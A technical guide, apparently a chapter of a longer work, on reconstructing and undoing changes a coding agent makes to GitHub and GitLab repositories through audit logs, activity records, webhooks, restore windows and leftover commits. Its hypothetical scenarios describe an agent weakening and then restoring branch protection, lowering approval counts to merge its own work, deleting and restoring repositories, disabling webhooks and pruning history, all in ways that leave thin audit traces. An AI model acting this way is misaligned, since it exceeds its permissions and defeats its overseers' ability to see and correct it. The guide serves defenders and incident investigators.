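By default, GitLab records a push that affects more than three branches and tags as a single bulk event, according to its *Push event activities limit and bulk push events*. The event includes the number of refs but not their names or hashes.

In GitLab 17.6.5, the server applies the limit separately to creations, deletions and other pushes, and counts branches separately from tags, as Debian's *process_ref_changes_service.rb* shows. A push that moves three branches and deletes three others should therefore produce six normal events, but one that deletes four branches produces only a bulk event. An agent that runs `git push --mirror` from a copy with few branches could delete dozens of branches and leave one entry with no branch names. An attack that moves most of a project's tags at once would have the same result.

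The missing hashes may still be in earlier events. The last individual event for each branch before the bulk deletion has a `commit_to`, which should be the commit the branch pointed to when it was deleted. Mira can collect these events and compare their branch names with the branches that still exist to identify the deleted ones. This fails for a branch whose latest push was part of a bulk event or is more than three years old.

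On self-managed installations and GitLab Dedicated, GitLab's single-tenant hosted service, an administrator can raise the limit. GitLab warns that setting it to 0 doesn't turn it off. In the 17.6.5 code, a limit of 0 would turn every push into a bulk event, even a push to a single branch, so the project would stop collecting hashes.

### Webhooks and server logs

As on GitHub, a push webhook set up in advance can fill the gap. GitLab's *Webhook events* shows an example message with the full ref, the `before` and `after` hashes, and the user's name and ID. The ancestry test works the same way on these hashes. The message lists only the newest 20 commits but gives the total in a separate field. Webhooks have their own limit on the number of refs, and in the 17.6.5 code GitLab doesn't send project webhooks for a set of changes that exceeds it. A push that deletes dozens of branches may therefore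 be missing from this record too.

Administrators of self-managed installations can also search the server's log files. According to an older edition of GitLab's documentation, one of these files, `audit_json.log`, contains many audit events, but some events are available only through streaming. An administrator should therefore make a test push and check the file before relying on it to record Git operations.

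## Changes to settings, permissions and protection rules

An agent with an administrator's token can change the rules that limit it and who has access to a repository. The activity records where Mira found her old hashes don't include such changes, so she must use the audit log. The log records changes to settings much better than it records pushes, but only some of its entries include the old value.

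### How an entry shows the old value

GitHub's list of audit log events gives the possible fields for each type of event, but GitHub doesn't promise that every entry fills them all in. In that list, the `repo.access` event, which records a change of visibility, has both `visibility` and `previous_visibility`. The `repo.update_default_branch` event, which records a change of default branch, has no field for the old branch or the new one.

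An event's name can show both the old and new values of a setting, but only if the setting has two possible values. For example, `repo.archived` means that someone archived the repository, so it wasn't archived before.

GitLab puts the values in the `details` object, often under the names `change`, `from` and `to`. If an agent allowed force pushes on `main`, the entry would look roughly like this, shortened and adapted from a test in GitLab's code:

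```json
{
  "author_name": "Mira",
  "event_type": "protected_branch_allow_force_push_updated",
  "details": {
    "change": "allow force push",
    "from": false,
    "to": true,
    "target_type": "ProtectedBranch",
    "target_details": "main"
  }
}
```

GitLab's *Audit events API* has similar samples for merge request settings. In one of them, `from` is an empty string, presumably because nobody had set a value. Other samples have only a message, such as "Project archived". Since GitLab doesn't define a schema for `details`, an administrator who depends on a particular event should make a test change and look at the event it produces.

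Programs that collect these entries can also lose data. In `project_group_link_updated`, the event for a change in a group's access to a project, `change` is an object instead of text, as GitLab's *fix(audit_events): Add support for object-valued details.change* explains. GitLab's Go client library couldn't read the object, so it rejected the whole batch of events. Some other events have a list named `changes`, which the library dropped without an error, according to GitLab's bug report. Both problems affected records of permission changes, so a team that used an older version of the library may have gaps in its records.

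The two platforms compare as follows. "No sample" means that GitLab logs the change but its documentation doesn't show which values the entry contains.

| Change | GitHub's entry | GitLab's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Repository visibility | Old and new values | Probably old and new values |
| Member's role | Old and new values | No sample |
| Default branch | Neither value | No sample |
| Force pushes allowed or blocked | New value | Old and new values |
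| Branch protection removed | A few of the old settings | The main old settings |
| Events that a webhook reports | Old events | No entry |
| Default permissions of automated jobs | Neither value | No sample |
| Secret or variable | Name only | No sample |

### Visibility and other repository properties

If an agent makes `shop` public on GitHub, Mira can see from the `repo.access` entry whether it was private or internal before, and she can set it back. Setting it back doesn't remove copies that other people made while it was public. GitHub logs ZIP downloads as `repo.download_zip`, which may help her find some of those copies.

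GitHub also keeps the old value when someone renames a repository or a branch. A search for a repository's current name may miss entries from before the change, but entries also have a `repo_id` field, which should stay the same.

The default branch is harder to restore. An agent that changes it from `main` to `fix` redirects new clones and pull requests to `fix`, but the log shows only that a change took place. An older clone can help, because Git saves the server's default branch when it makes the clone. This command prints it:

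```
git symbolic-ref refs/remotes/origin/HEAD
```

GitLab records a change to a project's visibility as `project_visibility_level_updated`. The documentation has no sample of this event, but the samples for other project settings have `from` and `to`, so this one probably does too. A project also has separate access settings for its repository, issues, wiki, snippets and other features, so an agent can open one part of a project to more people without changing the project's visibility. Each setting has its own event, such as `project_feature_repository_access_level_updated`.

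### Members and roles

GitHub's `repo.update_member` event records the old and new permissions, including the standard role that a custom role builds on. The events for adding and removing a member, `repo.add_member` and `repo.remove_member`, have no permission field.

If an agent removes one of Mira's colleagues from `shop`, the log shows the removal but not whether the colleague could only read the code or also administer the repository. The latest `repo.update_member` entry for that account would show this. If nobody ever changed the colleague's permission, no such entry exists, and Mira has to ask or check a saved list of members.

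An agent can also raise an account's permission by removing the account and adding it again with more access. The log then has a removal and an addition, but neither entry shows the permission level. Mira would have to look up the account's current access to notice the difference.

GitLab's `member_updated` event covers changes to a member's role and membership expiry date. An entry could therefore record a routine extension or a promotion to a more powerful role, and only its details would show which. GitLab gives no sample of those details.

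There are two other ways to change access on GitLab that a search for a person's name could miss:

- An agent can invite a whole group to a project. According to GitLab's table of event types, the events for creating and deleting such a link have group scope, while the event for updating it has project scope. Mira should search the group's log as well as the project's.
- An agent can edit a custom role, which changes what everyone with that role can do. GitLab logs this as `member_role_updated`, in the log of the group or the whole installation, and no individual's membership changes.

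### Branch protection on GitHub

GitHub has two systems for protecting branches. A branch protection rule applies to a branch name or a pattern of names. A ruleset is a named collection of rules with conditions for where they apply and a list of accounts that can bypass them. When a ruleset changes, GitHub's audit log events contain much more of the earlier settings than the events for branch protection rules do.

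GitHub has a separate event for each branch protection setting, such as required reviews, signed commits or force pushes. Nearly all of these events contain only the new value. An exception is `protected_branch.update_name`, which includes the old name pattern.

The missing old value matters most when a setting has more than two options. GitHub defines three levels for required pull request reviews: 0 for off, 1 for everyone except administrators, and 2 for everyone. If an agent turns reviews off, the entry contains 0, and the old level could have been 1 or 2. The `protected_branch.authorized_users_teams` event shows that the list of accounts that can bypass a protection changed, but it has no field for the accounts on the list.

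When someone deletes a rule, the `protected_branch.destroy` event records the rule's name, whether it restricted branch creation, and its enforcement levels for required deployments and the merge queue (which merges approved pull requests in order). Neither this event nor the one for creating a rule includes the settings for reviews, status checks, signed commits, force pushes or branch deletion. To rebuild a deleted rule, someone has to find the latest update event for each setting, and settings that nobody changed after the rule was created may have no entry.

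Another event, `repository_branch_protection_evaluation.disable`, records when someone switches off branch protections for a whole repository. A search for event names that start with `protected_branch` won't find it.

The ruleset events have these fields for the ruleset's contents:

| Event | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| `repository_ruleset.create` | Enforcement, rules, conditions and bypass accounts | Nothing, since there was no earlier state |
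| `repository_ruleset.update` | Old and new enforcement, old name, and the rules, conditions and bypass accounts that someone added, deleted or updated | Possibly the old parameters of an updated rule |
| `repository_ruleset.destroy` | Enforcement, rules and bypass accounts | Conditions |

If an agent removes a rule from a ruleset, the `ruleset_rules_deleted` field should show which one. If it edits a rule, for example by lowering the number of required approvals, the change appears in `ruleset_rules_updated`. GitHub doesn't state whether that field includes the previous number of approvals.

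The conditions missing after a deletion determine which branches the ruleset covered. Mira can reconstruct them by starting with the `repository_ruleset.create` entry and applying any later updates. All of these events have a `ruleset_id`, so she can match them even if someone renamed the ruleset. Branch protection events have only the rule's name or pattern, so she has to track each renaming herself.

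A search for a branch name can also miss changes to a rule that protects the branch through a pattern. If a rule for `release/*` protects `release/2.1`, a change to the rule will probably appear under `release/*`, so a search for `release/2.1` won't find it.

### Branch protection on GitLab

GitLab's audit entries for protected branches used to give little detail. In GitLab's *Add more details to Protected Branches audit events*, a user asked for entries that would show auditors who had gained or lost permission to push and merge, and whether the force-push setting had changed. Käppler's *Add more details to Protected Branches Audit Events* added the code for this to GitLab 14.3 in 2021.

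In that version, GitLab records the old and new values of four settings:

- who can push
- who can merge
- whether the branch accepts force pushes
- whether code owners have to approve changes

GitLab creates a separate entry for each changed setting. In one of the tests, a single save changes who can push and who can merge, and this creates two entries. Several entries with nearly the same time can therefore come from one action. GitLab creates no entry for an update it rejects as invalid.

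When someone removes a branch's protection, GitLab's `protected_branch_removed` entry includes the message "Unprotected branch" and the values of all four settings. The message confirms that the event records the removal of protection, not the deletion of the branch. Mira can use the values to restore the main settings without searching through older entries. GitHub's `protected_branch.destroy` entry doesn't include enough information to do this.

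The event names are less reliable than the details. GitLab's *Add a meaningful audit event name for `allow_force_push` in Protected Branches* explains that the force-push change originally shared the name `audit_operation` with unrelated events. According to GitLab's *Update Audit event description to "allowed to push and merge"*, `protected_branch_allow_force_push_updated` can also result from a change in who can push and merge. An alert based on that name alone could therefore report that force-pushing was allowed when someone was only added to the push list.

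The text in `change` is a better guide, but it has varied too. GitLab's *Audit event for "allowed to push and merge" name inaccurate* describes a customer on version 16.7 who found that an entry about the "allowed to push and merge" setting was labelled only "allowed to push". A search of older records should include both phrases.

GitLab also has push rules, which reject pushes based on their content or the account that makes them. They can require signed commits, block files that look like secrets or stop people from deleting tags with a push. Project push rules once produced no audit events, according to GitLab's *Capture changes to a project's push rules in project-level audit events*. GitLab added most of the current events for these rules in version 18.6, so earlier changes to them may have left no entry.

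Each push rule now has its own event, such as `project_push_rules_reject_deny_delete_tag_updated` for the rule about deleting tags. The event name doesn't show whether someone switched the rule on or off, and GitLab has no sample that shows the values. GitLab's *Add audit event for push rule changes made by administrator* notes that the code logs changes for groups and projects, and asks for events when an administrator changes push rules. Until GitLab adds them, some changes by administrators may be missing.

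### Webhooks and keys

A webhook can preserve the hash that a branch pointed to before a force push or deletion, so a change to the webhook can leave a gap in the evidence. An agent can cause this gap by deleting the webhook, or by leaving it active but removing pushes from the list of events it reports.

GitHub logs a change to the list of events a webhook reports as `hook.events_changed`, and the entry includes the previous list in `events_were`. GitLab has audit events for creating and deleting a webhook but none for editing one, at least up to version 19.2. If an agent stops a GitLab webhook from reporting pushes or changes its address, the audit log may not record it. The receiving server's records would show only that the messages stopped. A team that depends on a webhook could make a small test push every day and check that a message arrives.

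If an agent adds an SSH key and leaves it in place, anyone with the matching private key can still use it after the team revokes the agent's token. GitHub's `public_key.create` event records the key, its title, its fingerprint and whether it is read-only. A new deploy key that isn't read-only deserves particular attention because its holder can push.

`public_key.delete` has the same fields, so Mira should be able to add a deleted key again with the same access. The event for an updated key has no separate fields for the old values, so she would have to compare it with the entry from when the key was created.

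GitLab logs when deploy keys are added or removed and when project access tokens are created or deleted. It also logs failed attempts to create a project access token, which can show that an agent tried to get a new credential even though nothing in the project changed.

### Workflow permissions

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running automated jobs, called workflows. Each workflow can use a temporary token named `GITHUB_TOKEN`. An agent that can edit a workflow file can run its own code with this token, so the token's default permissions affect how much the agent can do indirectly.

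GitHub logs a change to those defaults as `repo.set_default_workflow_permissions`, but the event has no field for the old or new permissions. The `repo.set_workflow_permission_can_approve_pr` event records a change to whether workflows can create and approve pull requests, but doesn't show whether someone allowed or blocked this. For both, Mira has to look up the current setting and compare it with a saved copy.

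Other Actions events have more:

- `repo.update_actions_settings` has the old and new policies.
- `repo.update_actions_access_settings`, which is about other repositories' use of this one in their workflows, also has both.
- `repo.set_actions_fork_pr_approvals_policy`, for approving workflows that come from public copies of the repository, has only the new policy.
- `repo.set_actions_retention_limit` has only the new limit for how long GitHub keeps job logs and files.

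When an agent ran its commands in a workflow, any reduction in the retention limit is worth checking, because the job's log may be the best record of those commands.

An agent can also register its own machine to run a repository's jobs. GitHub logs this as `repo.register_self_hosted_runner`, which has no field for the machine's name. The `repo.self_hosted_runner_online` event has that field, but GitHub doesn't show the event in the log's web interface.

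GitLab's equivalent of the workflow token is `CI_JOB_TOKEN`. A project can list other projects and groups whose jobs may use their tokens to access it. GitLab has separate events for adding and removing an entry, so the event's name shows which happened. It records changes to what those jobs can do under a single event, `secure_ci_job_token_policies_updated`, so Mira would need the event's details or an earlier copy of the settings to tell whether permissions were added or removed.

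### Secrets and variables

Workflows often need passwords and access keys, which GitHub stores as secrets. GitHub logs when someone creates, updates or removes a secret. The entry includes the secret's name but not its value, so people with access to the log can't read it there.

If an agent overwrites a deployment password stored as a secret, the audit log shows which secret changed and when, but not the old value. The team has to get that from a password manager or create a new password, which is usually safer. GitHub's events for Actions variables, which hold less sensitive settings such as a server's address, also leave out the value, but an older workflow log may show what it was.

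GitLab logs changes to its CI/CD variables for projects, groups and whole installations. It also records when a variable is read through the API (`variable_viewed_api`) and when a project's CI/CD settings page is opened, but these two events are available only through streaming. They can help Mira decide which passwords to replace after an agent's session, because an agent can copy a password without changing it.

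### A rule relaxed and restored

Suppose `main` in `shop` points to commit M, and its protection rule blocks force pushes. An agent that uses Mira's administrator token allows force pushes, replaces M with commit N and blocks force pushes again. The audit logs should contain these entries, in this order:

| Time | Action | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:10 | Allow force pushes | `protected_branch.update_allow_force_pushes_enforcement_level`, with the new value | `protected_branch_allow_force_push_updated`, from false to true |
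| 15:11 | Replace M with N | `git.push`, without the branch or hashes | `repository_git_operation`, only in a stream |
| 15:12 | Block force pushes | The same event as at 15:10, with the new value | The same event as at 15:10, from true to false |

The settings at 15:13 show the same rule as at 15:09. The audit log in either platform's web interface shows two changes to the rule and nothing between them. Two opposite changes within a few minutes are a reason to check the activity record, which should show a push at 15:11 with old hash M and new hash N.

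GitHub logs an override for the force push only if the push breaks another requirement that the agent left in place, such as requiring changes to go through a pull request.

On GitLab, the two entries are enough to show that the agent restored the setting, because the first contains the old value and the second contains the final one. On GitHub, Mira has to infer the old value, which is fairly safe here because GitHub describes the setting as either enabled or disabled.

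Inferring the previous value from the new one is much less safe for a numeric setting than for an on/off setting. Suppose `main` requires two approvals, and the agent lowers the number to zero, merges its own change and then sets the number to one. The two `protected_branch.update_required_approving_review_count` entries contain 0 and 1. The second change looks like a restoration, but the rule is now weaker than it was originally, and neither entry contains the original value of 2.

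Mira can look for the original number in this order:

1. The latest earlier entry for the same setting and the same rule, whose new value was the one in force until the agent's change.
2. Entries under the rule's previous name, if a `protected_branch.update_name` entry shows that someone renamed it.
3. A saved copy of the configuration, if the log has no earlier entry.

The entry for the rule's creation won't help, because it has no field for the number of approvals.

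The agent could also delete the rule, push, and then create a new rule with the same name. On GitHub, the entries for the deletion and the creation omit most of the settings, so Mira can't tell from them whether the new rule is as strict as the old one. On GitLab, both entries include the four main settings, so she can compare them.

If a GitHub ruleset protects the branch instead, the agent might disable the ruleset and then re-enable it. Each change produces a `repository_ruleset.update` entry with the old and new enforcement setting, so Mira doesn't need a saved copy to see how that setting changed.

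Both platforms have APIs that a team can use to save its configuration before it changes. GitLab's *Protected branches API* returns each branch's push and merge permissions, force-push setting and code owner requirement. On the Premium and Ultimate plans, it also marks permissions inherited from the project's group. If someone relaxes an inherited permission at the group level, the team may have to look for the entry in the group's audit log.

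GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules* shows a sample list of rulesets with each one's name, enforcement level, and creation and update times. The list doesn't include the rules, so a backup script should follow the link to each ruleset and save the full version. The update time can reveal a temporary change. If an agent disabled a ruleset at 15:10 and enabled it again at 15:12, the ruleset's contents may match the saved copy exactly, but the update time should be later.

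A daily copy is enough to show what the settings were before the agent's two-minute change, as long as nobody else changed them after the last copy. The team should store the copies where the agent's token can't reach them, because an agent that can rewrite `main` can also rewrite copies kept in `shop`.

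## Deleted repositories and lost commits: what can be restored, and for how long

If the agent deletes the whole `shop` repository, Mira loses the activity view and the settings pages along with the code. Both platforms normally keep a deleted repository for a fixed period, during which someone with enough access can restore it. Commits lost from a repository that still exists have no fixed period and last until the platform's storage maintenance removes them, which on GitHub can take years.

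### The deletion event on GitHub

GitHub logs a deletion as `repo.destroy`. In the April 2026 list of audit log events, GitHub gives it the usual fields for the account, token, client program and repository, and a few others:

- `visibility`, which should show whether the repository was public, private or internal
- `oauth_application_id`, for an application acting on a user's behalf
- `actor_is_bot`
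- `request_method` and `request_category`, which GitHub doesn't define but which probably describe how the request reached GitHub

The event has no field for branches, commit hashes, members or teams, so it doesn't help in rebuilding the contents of `shop`. It can show which account deleted the repository and with which token. That list of fields also doesn't include `actor_is_agent`, so if the agent used Mira's account, the token and the client program are the best clues that she didn't delete the repository herself.

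A repository can also disappear from an organization when someone transfers it to another account. GitHub logs this as `repo.transfer_outgoing`, with a `new_nwo` field that probably contains the new owner and name. If Mira finds this event instead of `repo.destroy`, the code still exists, but she has to get it back from the new owner because she can't recover it through the restore page.

### Restoring a repository on GitHub

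The restore window is 90 days, according to the August 2026 copy of GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*. An organization's owners can restore its repositories, and anyone can restore those that belonged to their own personal account. If Mira was only an administrator of `shop`, she needs an owner to do the following:

1. Open the organization's settings and select "Deleted repositories" in the sidebar.
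2. Click "Restore" next to `shop`.
3. Read the warning and confirm.

A deleted repository can take up to an hour to become available for restoration, so its absence from the list of restorable repositories just after deletion doesn't mean it is permanently lost.

Forks are the main exception. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account that stays linked to the original, and a repository and its forks make up a fork network. An owner can't restore a repository in a fork network unless every other repository in the network has been deleted or detached. Even one stranger's fork prevents this, so popular public projects are the least likely to be restored this way.

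The alternative is to ask GitHub Support. In April 2026, GitHub limited this help to customers on paid plans. The later copy of the guide doesn't mention the limit, but a project on a free plan can't count on getting help.

The forks that prevent the restore may still contain the code. GitHub shares storage between the repositories in a fork network. Leon demonstrated this for the security company Truffle Security in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* (2024) by deleting a repository that had a fork and then opening its commits through the fork, including commits the fork had never synced. If Mira has saved the hash of the last commit on `main`, she can try to open that commit in any surviving fork. If it opens, she can recover the files and history, but not issues or pull requests.

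Restoring a repository doesn't bring back its team permissions. The `repo.destroy` event doesn't contain them either, so someone has to set them again from a saved list. The April copy of the guide also warned that restored issues would have no labels. GitHub has since removed that sentence, perhaps because it fixed the problem, but the labels are still worth checking after a restore.

On Enterprise Server, enterprise owners can restore deleted repositories from the site administration dashboard. They can also restore a repository that belonged to a fork network, but it won't rejoin the network. Release attachments, such as compiled programs, are not restored. The server usually keeps a deleted repository for 90 days and then purges it, unless the repository owner's account is under a legal hold.

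### Whether a restore leaves an event

GitHub's April 2026 list has no event for restoring a repository. It does include `codespaces.restore`, for a cloud development environment, and `repo.pages_soft_delete_restore`, for a website hosted from a repository. GitHub may have an unlisted event for restoring repositories, which an owner can check by deleting and restoring an empty test repository.

If the log doesn't record restorations, the entries for a restored `shop` would show a deletion followed by ordinary activity in a repository that supposedly no longer exists. An agent with an owner's token could remove every team's access to a repository by deleting it and restoring it an hour later. An investigator who saw the repository in its usual place might never look for a deletion. Checking `repo.destroy` events and their times against the list of current repositories would reveal this.

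### Deletion on GitLab

GitLab deletes a project in two steps. It first marks the project as pending deletion, and during this period someone with the Owner role can restore it. It then removes the project permanently, either when the waiting period ends or when someone requests immediate removal. GitLab's *Infrastructure Department Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that a project can't be restored after that.

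The waiting period is 30 days on GitLab.com. It is also 30 days by default on self-managed servers and GitLab Dedicated, where administrators can set it to anything from 1 to 90 days, according to GitLab's *Control access and visibility*. Pending deletion is available on every plan, including Free. Older guides give different answers because GitLab changed the rules several times:

| When | Change |
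|---|---|
| Version 16.0, May 2023 | Delayed deletion became the default on Premium and Ultimate, with 7 days on GitLab.com |
| Version 18.0 | Free and personal projects got delayed deletion and the option to restore |
| July 10, 2025 | The wait on GitLab.com rose from 7 to 30 days |
| Version 18.5, October 2025 | A server-wide setting began to control immediate deletion |

GitLab announced the first change in 2023 (GitLab, 2023) and the longer wait in 2025 (GitLab, 2025). GitLab's documentation for November 2026, during the version 19 series, still gives 30 days.

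### Immediate deletion

It is less clear whether an agent can skip the wait before deletion on GitLab.com. GitLab's *Support disabled deletion section in group/project settings* introduced a setting that allows immediate deletion, which is on by default for self-managed servers and off for GitLab.com and GitLab Dedicated. Server administrators can delete immediately whatever the setting. *Rollout of allow_immediate_namespaces_deletion* scheduled the change on GitLab.com for October 20, 2025, and GitLab calls the new behavior "mandatory delayed deletion" in its *Feedback issue*. In a copy of the version 18 help pages, which also ship with its self-managed software, GitLab tells GitLab.com customers to open a support ticket if they need a project removed immediately.

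The November 2026 page no longer mentions that restriction. GitLab now tells users on all its offerings that deleting a project a second time, with a button called "Delete permanently", removes it immediately. GitLab may have lifted the restriction or only dropped it from the page. Until a team has tested this on an empty project, it should assume that an agent with the Owner role can permanently delete a project within minutes.

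An agent can do this through the API too. GitLab's *Allow immediate deletion of projects using API* added two parameters for removing a project that is already pending deletion. For a project with the number 4711, the two requests would be:

```
DELETE /projects/4711
DELETE /projects/4711?permanently_remove=true&full_path=example-group%2Fshop
```

The second request has to include the project's full path, which makes an accident less likely. An agent that repeats the first request after a timeout shouldn't destroy the project, but it could if it reads the error message and adds the missing parameters.

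On Premium and Ultimate, administrators of self-managed servers and GitLab Dedicated can prevent both steps by allowing only administrators to delete projects. An agent then needs an administrator's token, not just an Owner's, to start the deletion.

### A project that is pending deletion

A GitLab project pending deletion is read-only, so nobody can push, add members, change its visibility or edit its protected branches. Its scheduled pipelines, which are automated jobs, stop running. To restore the project, an Owner selects "Restore" from its Actions menu or from the "Inactive" tab of the project list.

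While the project is read-only, users with enough access can still delete uploaded files, remove sensitive data from the repository and run a repository cleanup. Through the API, they can also delete webhooks and turn off integrations. An agent with a working token can therefore damage the project during the 30 days, so the token should be revoked before the project is restored.

If the person who started the deletion has lost access to the project by the time the wait ends, GitLab restores the project instead of deleting it. If that person regains the Owner role or administrator access before the final job runs, GitLab deletes the project.

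Suppose the agent schedules the deletion of `shop` with Mira's token, and her company removes her from the project while it investigates. If nothing else changes, the project will be restored after 30 days. But if the company clears Mira after two weeks and makes her an Owner again, the project will be deleted when the wait ends. To prevent this, someone should explicitly restore the project before giving her access back. Revoking only the agent's token probably won't cancel the deletion, because Mira's account keeps its access.

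### GitLab's deletion events

GitLab has a separate audit event for each step, all since version 15.11. The events don't all have the same scope, as the table of event types from GitLab shows:

| Event | What happened | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| `project_deletion_marked` | Someone scheduled the project for deletion | Group or instance |
| `project_restored` | The project came back from pending deletion | Project |
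| `project_destroyed` | GitLab removed the project for good | Group or instance |

Mira should look for a deletion in the group's log and for a restore in the project's log. If she reads only the group's log, a project that someone restored within the hour may still appear to be waiting for deletion. The group's log doesn't belong to the project, so it should still be there after the project is gone.

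The time between `project_deletion_marked` and `project_destroyed` shows how a project was deleted. On GitLab.com, if the events are about 30 days apart, the waiting period ran out. If they are minutes apart, someone requested immediate removal, which required them to act twice. A `project_destroyed` event with no earlier mark suggests that the deletion skipped the pending state. In July 2025, GitLab was still working on applying the waiting period to deletions from the administrators' area.

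A `project_restored` event followed closely by `project_destroyed` may be part of a deletion. To override the deletion delay, administrators following GitLab's guide restore the project and then delete it from the administrators' area.

GitLab logs another event, `inactive_project_scheduled_for_deletion`, when it schedules a project for deletion because nobody has used it. This event is worth checking for before anyone blames an agent for the disappearance of an unused repository.

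Searching by name can fail to find a deleted GitLab project. GitLab announced in July 2025 that it would automatically rename a deleted project's path so that a new project could use the old path immediately. An agent could then delete `shop` and create an empty project with the same name. The numeric project ID is a safer way to tell the two apart.

### Restoring a deleted branch

If `shop` still exists and only a branch is missing, Mira can restore the branch by creating a new ref. On GitHub, this is simplest if the missing branch, `fix`, had a pull request. Mira opens the closed pull request and clicks "Restore branch", which recreates the branch at the pull request's last commit.

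This works because GitHub keeps its own read-only ref for each pull request. For pull request 12, the ref is `refs/pull/12/head`, and it stays after the branch is gone. Mira can also fetch it into a local copy:

```
git fetch origin pull/12/head:recovered
```

The ref moves when someone force-pushes the branch. In the earlier example it would point to D, the squashed commit, so the button would restore D but not B and C. To recover those, Mira needs the old hash from the activity record or another source described above. She can also check the pull request's timeline, which shows the old and new hashes for each force push.

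With a hash, she doesn't need a pull request. Each platform's API can create a branch at any commit it still stores. The first request below is for GitHub, and the second is for GitLab:

```
POST /repos/example-org/shop/git/refs
{"ref": "refs/heads/recovered", "sha": "C"}

POST /projects/example-group%2Fshop/repository/branches?branch=recovered&ref=C
```

Creating a new branch, such as `recovered`, is better than moving `fix` back, because moving `fix` would make D unreachable. The new branch also makes B and C reachable again, which protects them from the platform's storage maintenance, so it is worth creating as soon as Mira knows the hash, even if she hasn't decided what to keep.

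If the platform no longer has commit C but a colleague has a copy, the colleague can upload it with `git push origin C:refs/heads/recovered`. A matching hash shows that the colleague's commit is the lost one.

GitLab also keeps a ref for each merge request, such as `refs/merge-requests/12/head`. Since version 16.6, it has deleted these refs 14 days after the merge request closes or merges, so they help only with recent mistakes.

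### How long unreachable commits last

Git removes unreachable commits through garbage collection, which by default spares objects less than two weeks old.

The two weeks start when Git last wrote the object to disk, which may have been well before the force push. Commit C could therefore disappear less than two weeks after the agent replaced it. It could also last much longer, because Git doesn't delete it until garbage collection runs.

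In a local copy, the reflog delays this. Git doesn't delete commits listed in the reflog, and by default it keeps an entry for 30 days after it was made if the branch no longer leads to that commit. A colleague who had `fix` checked out at C and then reset it to D could normally recover C for at least that long.

GitHub doesn't publish how long it keeps unreachable commits on its servers. In its guidance on removing sensitive data, GitHub warns that commits stay accessible by their hashes after a force push, and tells customers to contact support if they need them removed. Someone who has the hash can usually open such a commit on the website, where GitHub adds a notice that the commit doesn't belong to any branch in the repository.

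GitLab runs garbage collection as part of its routine maintenance, called housekeeping, so unreachable commits don't last as long. But GitLab protects some commits from deletion by creating refs to them. When it needs to refer to a commit later, for example because a pipeline ran on it or it belonged to a merge request, it adds a ref under `refs/keep-around/` named after the commit's hash. Cloning doesn't copy these refs, and they don't appear in the list of branches.

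Mira may therefore still be able to recover C from GitLab after the force push if a pipeline tested it, because the pipeline's hidden ref keeps both C and its parent B. If the agent pushed C to a branch with no pipeline and no merge request, there may be nothing to keep it, and housekeeping can remove it after the grace period. This could explain why, in the user report mentioned earlier, GitLab could no longer provide the commit for a webhook hash.

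### Recovering force-pushed commits on a large scale

The best public evidence of how long GitHub keeps these commits comes from a search for leaked passwords. Developers who commit a password by mistake often remove the commit and force-push, believing this deletes it. Brizinov, working with Truffle Security, tested that belief in *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets* (2025).

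Brizinov searched GH Archive, a public collection of GitHub's event feed, for push events since 2020 that contained no new commits. Such an event usually means someone moved a branch back to an earlier commit. Brizinov requested the commits in the events' `before` fields from GitHub and scanned them with TruffleHog, Truffle Security's program for finding passwords and keys.

The affected organizations paid about $25,000 in rewards for the secrets that Brizinov found. One of the secrets was a token with administrator access to all the repositories of Istio, a widely used open-source networking project. Brizinov concluded that GitHub seems to keep removed commits forever.

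That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The search shows that many commits survived for up to five years, but not that all of them did, and GitHub hasn't promised to keep any. Mira still has a reasonable chance of recovering work overwritten by a force push months ago. But if the agent committed a password, anyone who followed the public feed at the time has the commit's hash, so the password needs replacing even if the commit disappeared from the branch a minute later.

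The method also misses some force pushes. When the agent replaced B and C with D, the push contained a new commit, so a search for empty pushes would skip it. GitHub has since removed the number of commits from its public push events, so anyone repeating the search on newer data has to compare the two hashes instead.

### Removing data for good on GitLab

GitLab gives project owners tools that delete content from a repository's history. Teams use them to remove leaked passwords or very large files, but an agent with the Owner role can use them too. Unlike a force push, these tools are meant to make the deleted content unrecoverable.

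One tool removes blobs, the objects in which Git stores file contents. The user supplies the blobs' identifiers, and GitLab rewrites the commits that contained them. The saved audit log records this as `project_blobs_removal`. The other replaces every occurrence of a given text with `***REMOVED***` and creates a `project_text_replacement` event. Both rewrite history, so commit hashes in older activity events may no longer match anything in the repository.

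GitLab's short descriptions of these events don't include the file names or the replaced text. An investigator can tell when something was removed and under which account, but will probably need to compare the files in an old clone with those in the current repository, which should show what is missing.

The removed content can stay in storage until housekeeping deletes it. A user can start housekeeping manually and have it prune unreachable objects, which can remove them much sooner than the routine schedule. GitLab logs this as `manually_trigger_housekeeping`. The entry alone isn't suspicious, since administrators also run housekeeping to save space. If it comes a few minutes after a force push or branch deletion from the same account, someone may have tried to make the change irreversible.

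A repository cleanup removes more. The user first rewrites the history with a separate program, which produces a list of old and new hashes, and uploads that list to GitLab. GitLab then removes its internal refs, including hidden ones, to the old commits and prunes objects more than 30 minutes old. After a cleanup, a pipeline that once tested commit C no longer keeps it from being pruned.

The order of work therefore matters when an agent has both lost useful code and leaked a password. Mira should copy C to a private repository outside GitLab before she removes the password from `shop`. If a colleague removes the password first, the tests that the agent dropped could disappear with it.

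Customers of GitHub's hosted service have no equivalent button. They rewrite the history themselves, force-push the result and ask GitHub's support staff to remove what remains. An agent can rewrite and force-push on its own, and the activity record should contain the old hash of each branch it rewrites. The final removal would still require GitHub's staff to agree to the request.

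## Telling an agent's actions from a person's

Mira can use the records in the previous sections to identify the account behind an action, but that account may be her own. If an agent pushes with her token, both platforms record the push under her name, as they would if she had run the command. Whether she can tell the agent's actions from her own depends mostly on who runs the agent and which credential it uses.

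### Four identities in one push

Suppose Mira's team runs a coding agent on its own server. The agent has a GitHub account, `shop-bot`, and pushes with one of that account's two access tokens. Mira asks it in the team's chat to repair a failing test. The agent amends a commit that her colleague Tomas wrote last week and force-pushes the result to `fix`. Four identities are now involved:

| Identity | In this push | Where to find it |
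|---|---|---|
| Actor | `shop-bot` | Audit event and activity record |
| Person who started the task | Mira | Chat history or the agent's session log |
| Credential | One of the bot's two tokens | `git.push` audit event |
| Commit author | Tomas | The commit |

Tomas did nothing that day. His name is on the new commit because Git keeps the original author when someone amends, rebases or cherry-picks a commit. Git changes only the committer, a second name that it normally takes from the configuration of the machine where the command ran. This command prints both names:

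```
git log --format="%h author=%an committer=%cn" fix
```

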